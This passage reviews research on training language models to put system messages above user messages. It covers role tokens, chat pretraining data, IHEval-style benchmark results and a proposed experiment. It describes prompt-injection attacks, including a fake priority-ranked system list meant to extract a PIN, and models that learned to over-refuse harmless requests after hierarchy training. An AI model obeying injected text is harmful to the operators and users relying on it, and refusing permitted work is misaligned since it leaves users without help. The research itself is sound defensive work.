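
### Models raised on chat

The models in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* saw turn markers from the first training step. They have only 8.8 to 29.5 million parameters because they are meant to run on devices such as smartwatches. The small model writes the first four to eight words of a reply while a much larger model in the cloud prepares the rest, so it needs to do little more than sound like an assistant from the first word.

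The best of the models that started with chat data averaged 39.0% on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, pretrained without instruction tuning, averaged 38.8% and 38.9%. Most of the scores are too close to guessing to show much about whether chat data helped. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, the Pythia models scored 58.0% and 62.2%, clearly above chance, and the chat model scored 57.2%. No model of the same size and design started with web text instead, so the effect of starting with chat is unknown.

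The 28-million-parameter model also explicitly refused 31 of 80 requests that an assistant shouldn't fulfil, so even a tiny model can learn refusal as part of how an assistant talks. But the researchers ran this test after fine-tuning, and these refusals depend only on the user's request, not on a system message.

Their data processing would also have weakened any standing instructions. To fit a limit of 1,024 tokens, they split long dialogues between turns, which can separate a reply from the instruction it was meant to follow, as wrapped packing does. They also divided overlong messages into "pseudo-turns", which presumably put some boundary markers in the middle of a speaker's message.

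The company Pleias has trained somewhat larger models entirely on synthetic tasks. *SYNTH* (2025) describes a dataset that expands about 50,000 Wikipedia articles into questions, arithmetic problems, editing tasks, creative writing and conversations, with worked reasoning before the answers. Pleias reports 79.6 million samples and about 75 billion tokens. It trained two models, with 56 million and 321 million parameters, on fewer than 200 billion tokens from the dataset, or at most about two and a half passes through it.

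Pleias reports that the larger model began to score above chance on MMLU within two hours of training and ended up best in its class. These are the company's own results, and they include no comparison with a matched model trained on web pages. The conversations are less natural than those in the micro models' data because Pleias assembled them from separately generated exchanges. *SYNTH* describes neither a chat template nor system messages, so it isn't clear whether these models saw role tokens.

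### Two parties, one asking and one answering

All of these datasets teach a model that a request calls for an answer, and the chat data also teaches it that speakers take turns. The datasets seldom include a third party with authority over the person asking. Cheng and colleagues place a document before the question, and Pleias gives the model up to ten sources, but these texts supply material for the answer, not instructions. The entries in *FineInstructions* most like system messages may be those from prompt libraries, which often tell a model what role to play. Three such libraries supplied 318 of the 21.5 million queries.

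In FineInstructions, the requester also nearly always gets what they asked for. Patel and colleagues removed harmful queries before making the templates, and the judge discarded answers that didn't address the request. A model trained on the roughly one billion examples therefore gets almost no chance to learn that someone else's rules can limit what a user can receive. This could make it harder to later teach the model to prioritize system messages, though nobody has tested this.

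Conversations with several turns include competing instructions, but these usually come from the same person, and the latest one is normally the one to follow. In the Peru conversation, the two instructions come from different roles, and a model that followed the latest one would answer in English. It can learn not to do this only from examples of conflicting instructions in which the speakers are marked.

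## What a model must learn to put the system message first

To answer the Peru question in French, a model must first detect that the system message asked for French and the user asked for English. It must also know that the system message ranks higher, and act on this ranking when it writes the first word of its reply, even though the request for English is more recent. A model that fails at any of these three steps answers in English, so the reply alone doesn't show which step failed. Early chat data might help a lot with detection but not at all with ranking.

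### What ordinary conversations teach at each step

A model gets more practice at detecting roles than at the other skills it needs to put the system message first. Users and assistants write differently, so identifying who wrote a message helps the model predict the next token. But in ordinary chats the role marker nearly always matches the writing style, so the model can use either to identify the role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models infer a passage's role largely from its style.

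Models get very little practice at ranking the system message above the user's. Suppose the system message asks for French and the user asks only for the capital of Peru. A reply in French is right if the system message ranks first, but it is also right if the two messages have equal authority and the model tries to satisfy both. From many such conversations, a model can learn to follow instructions in the system message, but not to put them ahead of the user's.

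Acting on the ranking is difficult because the model must disregard an instruction it would normally follow. Ordinary conversations train the opposite habit, because a user's latest instruction usually replaces their earlier ones. Guo and colleagues' wording of the hierarchy likewise gives priority to the later of two instructions with equal authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *IHEval* that instruction tuning typically trains models to follow the most recent request.

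Models can manage one of these steps and fail at another. In a test from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Google's Gemma-4-31B had a system message instructing it to answer only in English, and the user asked for French in the last message. The model obeyed the system message 61.7% of the time when there was one unrelated exchange between the two messages, and never when there were eight. Yet when asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. The direct question probably makes the task easier, since in normal use nothing prompts the model to look back for a conflict.

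Llama-3.1-8B has a similar gap. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), it followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. Just before the reply began, a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal activations which instruction would win, with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the conflicting instructions, their roles and their phrasing reached 80%. Predicting the winner from activations doesn't show that the model has learned the ranking, because any model that sometimes follows each side must be in a different internal state in the two cases. But in a smaller test with four conflicts, shifting the activations in a chosen direction raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13% to 53%, so the model was able to follow it much more often than it normally did.

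Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, also separates detecting a conflict from resolving it. Models showed stronger internal signs of conflict when a user contradicted the system message than when the disagreement involved social cues such as authority or consensus, but they resolved only the social conflicts consistently.

### A toy calculation

A hypothetical example illustrates how little of a chat dataset may show a model whether to rank the system message above the user. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 conversations, 10% have a system message, and in 1% of those the system message conflicts with the user. Suppose also that the assistant follows the system message in every conflict. Only 1,000 conversations then show the model which to put first.

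Now compare two rules that a model might learn, "follow the system message" and "follow the latest instruction". Suppose the first rule gives the observed reply a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. Each conflict then provides this much evidence for the first rule:

ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats

A nat is the unit of evidence that comes from using natural logarithms, and the training loss has the same unit.

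| Kind of conversation | Number | Evidence from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system message | 900,000 | 0 | 0 |
| System message, no conflict | 99,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict, reply follows the system message | 1,000 | 2.2 nats | about 2,200 nats |

Both rules predict the same reply in the other 999,000 conversations, so those conversations add nothing to the total. It would still be 2,200 nats if the developer added ten million more like them.

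Each conflict in which the assistant follows the user counts against the system-message rule by the same amount. If the assistant did this in 300 of the 1,000 conflicts, the total evidence would fall to (700 − 300) × 2.2, or about 880 nats. If it did so in half of them, the evidence would cancel out. Developers' chat data could easily contain many such conflicts, because models write much of it, and a model with weak system-message priority will write replies that favour the user.

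An ideal learner choosing between only these two rules would need very few conflicts. Even if it started with odds of a million to one in favour of the latest instruction, seven conflicts would be enough to make it favour the other rule, because 7 × 2.2 = 15.4, which is more than ln(1,000,000), or 13.8.

Language models don't learn this way. Training reduces the average loss, and 2,200 nats over a million conversations is 0.0022 nats per conversation. If a typical reply has 200 tokens with a loss of 1 nat each, learning the ranking would reduce the total loss by about one part in 90,000, much less than the model could gain by improving almost anything else.

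It also has many more rules available. "Follow the earliest instruction" also gives the French reply a probability of 0.9, so the 1,000 conflicts provide no evidence against it. Conversations in which users change their minds and correct an earlier instruction provide that evidence, even without a system message. A mix of conflicts and corrections therefore rules out more wrong rules than conflicts alone.

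### How often finished models follow the system message

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 3,538 examples from nine tasks. They presented each task in three ways: with all the instructions in one user message, with compatible instructions split between roles, and with a lower-ranking message that contradicted a higher-ranking one. In one task, the system message asks the model to extract the verbs from a text, while the user asks for a Spanish translation. Some tasks test tool outputs instead of user messages. The table gives the average scores of six models.

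| Model | One message | Split, compatible | Split, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

These models date from 2024, but the pattern is still informative. The models that did best and worst when messages conflicted were almost equally good with a single message, so general ability can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did best because of OpenAI's training on the hierarchy. Splitting Llama's instructions between roles was enough to lower its score by 13.5 points, so some of its failures have nothing to do with ranking.

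The models also tended to follow the latest instruction. The six models averaged 17.7 when the user's latest message contradicted a formatting rule in the system message, and 84.2 when the rule was in the latest message and an earlier turn contradicted it. The tone of the instructions mattered too. On the translation task, the average was 50.6 with a strict system message and a mild user message, and 10.4 with a mild system message and a strict user message.

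Zhang and colleagues then stated the ranking in the system message. Llama's average rose only from 14.0 to 17.1, and GPT-4o did worse on task execution, safety and tool use. The models may have already learned the ranking but failed to apply it, or they may have ignored the statement because it was itself in the system message.

### Separating the role from its position

A model can also do well under conflict without taking the role into account, for example by preferring whatever comes first. To check for this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Without a conflict, every model met the requirements at least 94% of the time, whichever role they came from. Under conflict, the models followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time.

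The researchers then put both requirements in one user message and measured how often the model followed the first one. The difference between the two results is their estimate of what the system role adds. It was 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B, 20 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 19 for the small Gemma-4-E4B. It was close to zero for Gemma-4-E2B and for Gemma-3-27B, whose chat template adds the system text to the user's message. It was negative for Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models, at −15, −26 and −29 points, so putting a requirement in the system message apparently made these models less likely to follow it.

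However, the control also changes whether the two requirements share a message. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found that this makes a large difference. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models in 26 configurations, running most models with reasoning both on and off. Their 1,080 scenarios keep the text of each instruction fixed and vary its position, its role and the label that introduces it. The first of two conflicting instructions won 72% to 95% of the time when they shared a message and 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. So the negative results for Qwen and Llama may be partly due to the split into two messages rather than the system role.

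The table shows how the three model families differed. Operator instructions come from whoever deploys the model and go in the system message, or in the developer message for gpt-oss. The percentages include only replies that followed one of the instructions.

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later instruction wins, with no operator involved | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
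| Operator instruction wins when it comes first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Effect of the real role compared with a label, in tool and file tasks | −6 to −49 points | −9 to −30 points | −11 to −14 points |

When instructions conflicted, Qwen 3 followed an early instruction from any source other than the operator 11% to 31% of the time, so operator instructions did worse than their position alone would predict.

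The last row comes from the most direct test of the role. Laddha and colleagues put the same instruction at the start of the conversation, either in the real system message or in a user message labeled "Operator policy for this deployment". In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the instruction was less successful in the system message than in the user message in every configuration. This is surprising, but the chat templates also put the tool descriptions in the system message, and these may have interfered with the instruction. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no such tools.

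For gpt-oss, the real role helped in the other tasks, by 11 to 14 points in formatting and by 19 to 26 points in tasks about the order of steps or whether to refuse. This is probably in part because OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its instruction hierarchy. But the family has only two models, and its chat format is also different. The smaller model often took no action, and if those replies are counted, it followed operator instructions only 35% of the time instead of 63%.

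In another experiment, each instruction carried a priority number, and the model had to follow the one with the lowest number. Among replies that followed either instruction, Qwen3.5-27B chose correctly in 94% without reasoning and 99% with it. The 99% falls to 87% if replies that followed neither instruction count as failures. On a similar but not identical task, the same model followed an early operator instruction over a later one in only 42% of cases without reasoning and 35% with it. So the model can apply a ranking when the rank is written beside each instruction, but it seems to lack a strong link between the system role and a high rank.

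### Learning the wrong rule

A model that usually obeys the system message may be following a different rule that happens to give the same answers. *The Illusion of Role Separation* fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be read either as input for the system message's task or as a separate instruction. In one example, the system message instructs the model to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user writes "What if humans could live forever?" and the target reply is "Hypothetical".

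The model's success rate rose from at most 10% to between 33% and 90% on four sets of hostile inputs that didn't resemble the training data. This improvement suggests that the model has learned to tell the roles apart.

But swapping the contents of the system and user messages barely changed the replies. The model had learned to follow the kinds of tasks that appeared in system messages during training, even when they came from the user. Adding swapped examples to the training data mostly fixed this, raising the success rates to between 72% and 96%. The same text now appeared in both roles, so the model could no longer rely on the type of task.

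The model then relied on closeness to the beginning of the text, the shortcut described in the first section. To confirm that distance was the cause, the researchers changed only the position numbers the model receives with each token. The further these numbers placed the system instruction from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction.

They guess that models are good at recognizing the start of a text but poor at using role markers, because little pretraining data contains such markers. They tried to strengthen the markers by training the markers' embeddings during fine-tuning, but this changed the scores by no more than 5 points. Adding a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages helped more on some tests, and raised one of Llama's scores from 33% to 62%. Neither result tests the guess. The first experiment used a couple of thousand fine-tuning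 examples, which is very different from spreading markers through billions of tokens of pretraining. The second made position a better clue to the role without making the model rely on the markers.

The researchers also examined a version of GPT-3.5 they had fine-tuned on hierarchy data in the style of Wallace and colleagues. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and the user made one. The researchers then added a sentence cancelling the restriction to either the user's message or the system message. The model should ignore the sentence in the user's message but follow it in the system message.

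| Refusal rate | Cancelled by the user | Cancelled by the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Training made the model less sensitive to the role, apparently because it learned to refuse whenever it saw such a sentence, no matter who wrote it. A test with the sentence only in user messages would miss this, because the model scores almost perfectly there. The experiment was small, with 50 prompts and ten replies to each. Refusing may also be a sensible response to a system message that contradicts itself.

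### Training on conflicts after pretraining

Training on the hierarchy began with Wallace and colleagues. For most conflicts, they trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, using SFT followed by RL from human feedback. Both versions received the same kind of general training, but only one was also trained on the hierarchy examples.

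The examples improved robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of conflict that the researchers had kept out of training. This was much more effective than just explaining the hierarchy in the system message. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the model had internalized the hierarchy. The results on new types of conflict support this, but the swap test on the other GPT-3.5 suggests that a model can also become more robust by recognizing suspicious text. Their model also became somewhat too cautious, ignoring or refusing more harmless requests on two of the tests for this.

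Mu and colleagues made a more realistic dataset from 1,850 system prompts that people had written for actual assistants. For each prompt, a model generated about five user messages that conflicted with it and five that didn't. This produced roughly 9,000 conflicts, nine times as many as in the toy example's million conversations. Fine-tuning on this data considerably improved how well models followed the system message. The researchers also tested system messages containing up to 20 simple rules that the user never contradicted, and the models almost always broke at least one. The real system prompts in their collection averaged about five rules.

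OpenAI returned to the problem with the IH-Challenge dataset. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three pitfalls in using RL to teach the hierarchy. A model may rank the instructions correctly but fail because they are complicated. A judge model may grade a subtle conflict incorrectly. And the model in training may learn to score well by refusing everything.

Guo and colleagues therefore used simple rules, such as including a particular word in the reply, and wrote a short program to check each one. During training, another model writes the lower-ranking message. It tries several versions on the model being trained, checks which ones make that model break the rule, and revises them. This search also addresses the weakness in the toy dataset, where conflicts are rare and the model soon handles the easy ones. Here, nearly every example is a conflict, and the conflicts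 get harder as the model improves.

GPT-5-Mini was already fairly reliable, but after this training its average on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table shows some results from tests that differed from the training tasks, along with two measures of general quality.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
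| System message against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten cases | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The model improved a lot against users, but it got no better at ranking the system message above the developer message. It may have learned mainly to resist users, who rank lower in both comparisons that improved. If so, a model doesn't learn the hierarchy as one general rule, and model developers have to train and test each pair of roles.

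Guo and colleagues also included tasks in which a request looks forbidden but is fine. When they left these out, robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score on harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831. The model with the highest score for following the hierarchy had partly learned to refuse, so results on conflicts are hard to interpret without also testing harmless requests.

### What conversations without conflicts can teach

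Role-structured data without conflicts can still improve detection, especially when the model can't tell a message's role from its style alone. If all the system messages in the data begin with "You are a helpful assistant", the model can recognize them without the role marker. A developer could avoid this by writing system messages in many different styles, or by putting the same kinds of requests in system messages and user messages.

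Such data can also teach a model to keep applying a system message throughout a conversation. If the system message asks for French and the user then asks ten unrelated questions, the tenth answer should still be in French. Predicting that answer correctly requires using the system message from far back in the text, even when no instructions conflict. This practice would help with a weakness that *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* reports in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In longer conversations, the model's reasoning increasingly left out or misstated the system message's instruction, whereas in short ones it usually noticed both instructions but ranked them wrongly. Pretraining documents made of isolated question–answer pairs don't train a model to follow an instruction across many turns.

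Following a system message when nothing conflicts with it is a separate skill from giving it priority. Llama-3.1-8B shows this most clearly: it succeeded at least 94% of the time on requirements that appeared only in the system message, but 10% of the time when instructions conflicted. More conversations without conflicts could raise the first figure a little, but they don't teach the model to put the system message first. They could even lower the second figure if they contain many user corrections and few system messages, because they would train the model to follow the latest instruction.

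They might still make later training on conflicts more effective. A model that already represents each message's role clearly might learn "follow the system message" more easily than "follow the earliest instruction", even if both rules fit the conflict examples equally well. The toy calculation can't show how large this benefit would be, because it measures how well each rule fits the data, not how easily a model learns it.

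## Whether earlier exposure makes the system message count for more

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies role-structured data before post-training and then measures system-message priority. A company may have run one privately, or a published one could be hard to find because its title is about another topic. The closest studies either measure priority without varying the early data or vary that data but measure other outcomes.

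### Bosses, experts and majorities

The suggestion that pretraining already teaches models whom to obey comes mainly from Geng and colleagues. They gave six finished models 1,200 prompts, built from 100 writing tasks and six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in English or in French. The system message contained one requirement and the user's message contained the other. The table shows the percentage of replies that met only the system message's requirement. The last column gives results from an earlier version of the paper, in which Geng and colleagues also labelled the requirements "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model which to follow in a conflict.

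| Model | One requirement, no conflict | System against user | System message insists | Labelled and ranked in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 75.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 71.4 |

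Average obedience ranged from 9.6% for Qwen to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini across all the tested arrangements of the system and user messages, including longer and more realistic prompts. The larger models can clearly follow a ranking when someone writes it out, but they don't treat the system role as a ranking.

Geng and colleagues then tested whether social cues work better. For three of the models, they put both requirements in one user message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern. In other versions, they attributed the requirements to a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a large majority and a minority. The percentages below cover only replies that met exactly one requirement.

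| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Every social cue scored higher than the system role, but a model that ignored the cue should still score about 50%, because the researchers varied both the order of the requirements and which of them came from the CEO. Qwen's 54.0% is therefore barely a preference. Claude's 32.4% means that it sided with the intern about twice as often as with the CEO, which is a surprising thing for a model to learn from text about workplaces. The majority did sway all three models, and GPT-4o mini responded to every cue.

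Message order could also explain the low scores for the system role. The system message always came first, so a model that tends to follow the latest message would score far below 50% even if it ignored roles. The social test put both requirements in the same message and varied their order, which removed this disadvantage. The two tests therefore differ in layout as well as in the kind of authority.

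The link to pretraining is still an inference from finished models. Bosses and experts also appear in post-training conversations, and raters may prefer replies that defer to expert opinion. The phrase "90% of surveyed experts" is also a reason to think an instruction is sensible, apart from anyone's authority. The researchers describe the results as preliminary evidence. An inexpensive direct test would be to write the same conflicts as office memos, have base models continue them, and see whether the preference exists before post-training.

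Even if the inference is right, it supports early exposure only to data in which one party overrules another. Stories and news reports include bosses who overrule their staff, but ordinary chats almost never include a system message that overrules a user, so adding more of them wouldn't teach the model the same thing.

Geng and colleagues also tried to teach the ranking late. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on four of the six kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two. The gains were inconsistent, even though training and testing used the same writing tasks. The researchers acknowledge that this was a minimal attempt and that more extensive pretraining or RL could give different results.

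### What late training fails to make up

Late training doesn't fully compensate for reasoning data missing from pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One version had only general text. In the other three, 20% of the text was questions with worked answers, taken from NVIDIA's large SFT-style collection, from a much smaller set of carefully chosen long solutions, or from both. Each model then went through SFT on 4.8 million reasoning examples, followed by RL.

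The model without early reasoning data did not catch up, even with more intensive SFT. The gap between it and the model trained with that data widened at each stage of post-training and reached 19% on expert-level benchmarks. Adding more SFT data of mixed quality did not improve the average score and lowered mathematics scores by 5%.

They also found that adding the carefully chosen solutions to the large collection hardly changed the base model's scores but raised them by another 4% after SFT. Comparing only base models would have missed this gain, and could miss a similar one from role-structured data.

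The advantage may come partly from the amount of data. Twenty percent of a trillion tokens is 200 billion. The 4.8 million SFT examples would have to average more than 40,000 tokens each to match that in one pass, but the context length in SFT was only about 32,000.

Reasoning is also a broad set of skills, whereas giving the system message priority is a single convention. In the toy calculation, an ideal learner needed only seven clear conflicts to learn it. A model could plausibly learn this convention late in training even if it couldn't learn mathematics then.

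Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an older experiment that is closer to role tokens, described in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a reserved control token meaning "good" or "bad" before it. They then started the finished model with the "good" token to get good text. On offensive language, this lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

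They compared this with adding the control tokens late, by fine-tuning ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining on the ratings for the remaining tokens, using several methods. On leaks of personal information, where lower is better, the model with control tokens throughout scored 0.0013. The best scores from fine-tuning were 0.0018 over the last half and apparently 0.0023 over the last tenth. The early model also resisted attack better, taking ten rounds of increasingly hostile prompts to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

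Here, too, the early model had more of the relevant data, and Korbak and colleagues link the benefit to the amount of feedback. A more important difference for system messages is that the training text constantly showed what the control tokens meant, because bad sentences followed the "bad" token, whereas an ordinary chat doesn't show that the system token outranks the user token. So the experiment is a better argument for early examples in which system and user messages conflict than for early role tokens alone. Developers might not need many of these examples, since Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data.

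### When to introduce safety data

Even if early data helps, introducing it earlier doesn't necessarily help more. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They began with text free of harmful content and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten with warnings, and conversations in which a harmful request is refused. In one set of runs, they also tagged harmful passages by scattering a special token through them.

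The best time to introduce the data depended on the method used to generate text. With ordinary sampling, introducing it after 20% or 60% of training gave the safest base models and the safest instruction-tuned models. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which can erode refusals, introducing it at about 20% worked best.

They also tried a search method called SafeBeam, which writes ten continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half in which the model gives the highest probability to the harmful-content tag. With this method, tagging from the beginning was usually best, except against suffixes optimized to break each model, where starting after 20% or 60% was more robust. Early tagging also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's activations.

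Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam benefits because it depends on a strong association between the tag and harmful content, which builds up throughout training. A role token would need a similarly strong association with authority, so their explanation is mildly encouraging for introducing role tokens early. However, ordinary chats would provide much less evidence of that association.

Starting earlier also meant more safety data, because training continued for 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens after that data was introduced. The researchers respond that more safety data didn't consistently make a model safer, so timing itself must matter. Their argument would be more convincing with several pretraining runs for each starting time. The error bars on the attack results seem to come from repeated sampling of the same models, so differences between pretraining runs could account for some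 of the pattern.

### A few contrary examples in fine-tuning

What a model learns about priority before post-training also matters only if it lasts through post-training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with an invented job, assigning ships to trade routes. They mid-trained one copy of a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. After general instruction tuning, both copies learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice.

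The researchers then tested cases where the two motives led to different choices. The table shows how often each model followed the motive from its mid-training.

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter model | Profit model |
|---|---|---|
| All consistent with both motives | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favour the opposite motive | 13% | 46% |

Only 164 examples were enough to reverse what 190 million tokens of mid-training had taught.

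Most chat data doesn't establish whether the system message takes priority over the user's, just as the consistent examples didn't establish whether charter or profit came first. If the comparison holds, early examples of conflict between the two messages could determine which one the model puts first, as long as post-training contains almost no evidence either way. But a few fine-tuning conversations in which the assistant gives in to the user could cancel the benefit. A developer who controls post-training could instead add a few hundred clear conflict examples there and skip the early data.

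Baines and colleagues also tested two of the charter's seven rules that appeared in mid-training but not in fine-tuning. Mid-training raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the mid-training data described the rules instead of demonstrating them. Documents explaining that system messages outrank users would therefore probably help less than conversations in which the assistant follows the system message over the user.

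The charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation after fine-tuning reversed its choices. Similarly, asking a model whether system messages outrank user messages is a poor test of which it will follow when they conflict.

These experiments concern motives rather than message roles. The mid-training documents had no chat formatting, and the fine-tuning conversations had no system messages. A habit tied to a role token might also be harder to overwrite than a motive learned from prose.

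### Early role tokens and later mismatches

The most specific argument for early exposure starts from the finding in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer roles largely from style, even though role tokens are more secure. When style and role tokens nearly always agree, training gives the model little reason to prefer the tokens. A model pretrained without role tokens will therefore tend to rely on style, which it can already interpret well.

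According to this entrenchment argument, developers should put role tokens into pretraining, so that the model learns to represent them before it settles on style as the cue for role. In post-training, they should add examples in which the token and the style disagree and only the token leads to the right reply. Without the early tokens, training on attacks may only teach the model to spot suspicious wording, which an attacker can change.

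Guo and colleagues give an example of an attack with this kind of mismatch. The text is written to look like a list of system instructions with priorities such as 100 and 1000, and it includes an instruction to reveal a four-digit PIN from the real system message. Only the role token shows whether the text is a system message.

The weak point of the argument is that ordinary chat data, however early it appears, contains almost no mismatches between role tokens and writing style. Pretraining on it also rewards the model for writing in a user's style after a user token, which may bind the two together. After billions of tokens of such data, the model could treat the token and the style as one clue instead of two, which would make later training on mismatches harder.

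Developers could avoid this by putting the same passages in different roles from the beginning. *The Illusion of Role Separation* did something similar during fine-tuning with swapped examples, which removed one shortcut but not the reliance on position. This suggests that mismatches introduced late in training can achieve a good deal by themselves. The improvement that Guo and colleagues got from RL on conflicts suggests the same, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what role-structured data GPT-5-Mini was trained on earlier.

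Because a model can recognize a role without obeying it, the mismatched examples also need replies that follow the ranking, such as withholding the PIN. To check whether the trained model relies on the token or the style, researchers could remove its internal representation of each in turn and see which removal changes the replies.

### Four formats, one set of conversations

A direct experiment would give the same conversations to copies of one pretrained model in four formats, followed by identical post-training.

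| Mid-training format | Conflicts | What the comparison with the previous row tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | None | — |
| Worded labels | None | Whether naming the speakers helps |
| Role tokens | None | Whether reserved tokens work better than words |
| Role tokens with conflict examples | In 2% of conversations | Whether seeing the ranking helps |

Creating the conflicts takes very little new text. In the Peru conversation, for example, adding "Please answer in English" creates the conflict, and the French reply stays the same, so every group of models trains on the same replies.

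A useful fifth format would present the conflicts with role labels written in ordinary words. If this worked as well as using role tokens, the benefit would come from the examples rather than the tokens.

*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) describes a way to strengthen such data by annotating conflict examples with the authority relations among the roles and giving these examples more weight in training. Extra weight makes sense when conflicts are rare, but in this experiment it would add another difference between the groups, so it is better left for a follow-up.

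Experimenters can take most of the training procedure from existing studies. The small mid-training tests in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draw half their data from the previous large run's mixture and half from the source under test. *TrajLong* (2026) compares mid-training datasets while keeping the token budget, background text and SFT the same. Role tokens and labels make conversations slightly longer, so experimenters should use the same conversations in every run and adjust the amount of background text to keep the total token counts equal.

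All the models should use the same role tokens in post-training. For models that haven't seen these tokens, the experimenters could initialize each one's embedding to the average embedding of ordinary tokens, as Poolside did. Otherwise, a difference between the models might come only from random embeddings disrupting the start of SFT.

Post-training should be run in two versions, one with no conflicts and one with many. The results on charter and profit suggest that early exposure is most likely to matter in the version with no conflicts. If its effect disappears in the version with many, early exposure is a substitute for conflict training, and developers who already do conflict training gain nothing from it.

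### Scoring with the roles swapped

Each test conflict should appear twice. In one version, the system message asks for French and the user asks for English. In the other, they swap languages. The score for the pair is

priority = ½ × (share of French replies when the system message asks for French + share of English replies when the system message asks for English)

A model scores 100% if it always follows the system message, 0% if it always follows the user, and 50% if it always answers in English or picks a language at random.

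Swapping the instructions doesn't separate the effect of the system role from the effect of position, because the system message still comes first. The experimenters should also test the two instructions in successive user messages, in the same order. If the model follows the earlier instruction 30% of the time in that test, and 55% of the time when that instruction is in the system message, the system role adds 25 percentage points.

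In that control, the model should follow the later instruction because the user has changed their mind. A model that always obeys the earliest instruction would get a perfect priority score but fail every control. The test should also include harmless requests, to catch models that refuse too much, and some user messages that look like system messages, as in the PIN attack, to test reliance on style.

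### How many prompts and how many training runs

Suppose one format leads to a priority score of 50% and another to 55%. The usual target for detecting such a difference is 80% power, meaning that the experiment would find it four times out of five. With the conventional 5% limit on false alarms, the number of prompts for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

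where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% limit and the 80% power. Putting in the numbers gives

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

This is more than the 1,200 prompts that Geng and colleagues used. Those prompts came from only 100 tasks and six pairs of requirements, so many weren't independent. Comparing three pairs of formats requires a stricter limit on false alarms, which raises the number to about 2,080. Detecting a difference of two points instead of five would take about 9,800 prompts. Giving every model the same prompts usually reduces these numbers, because a hard prompt then affects both sides of the comparison.

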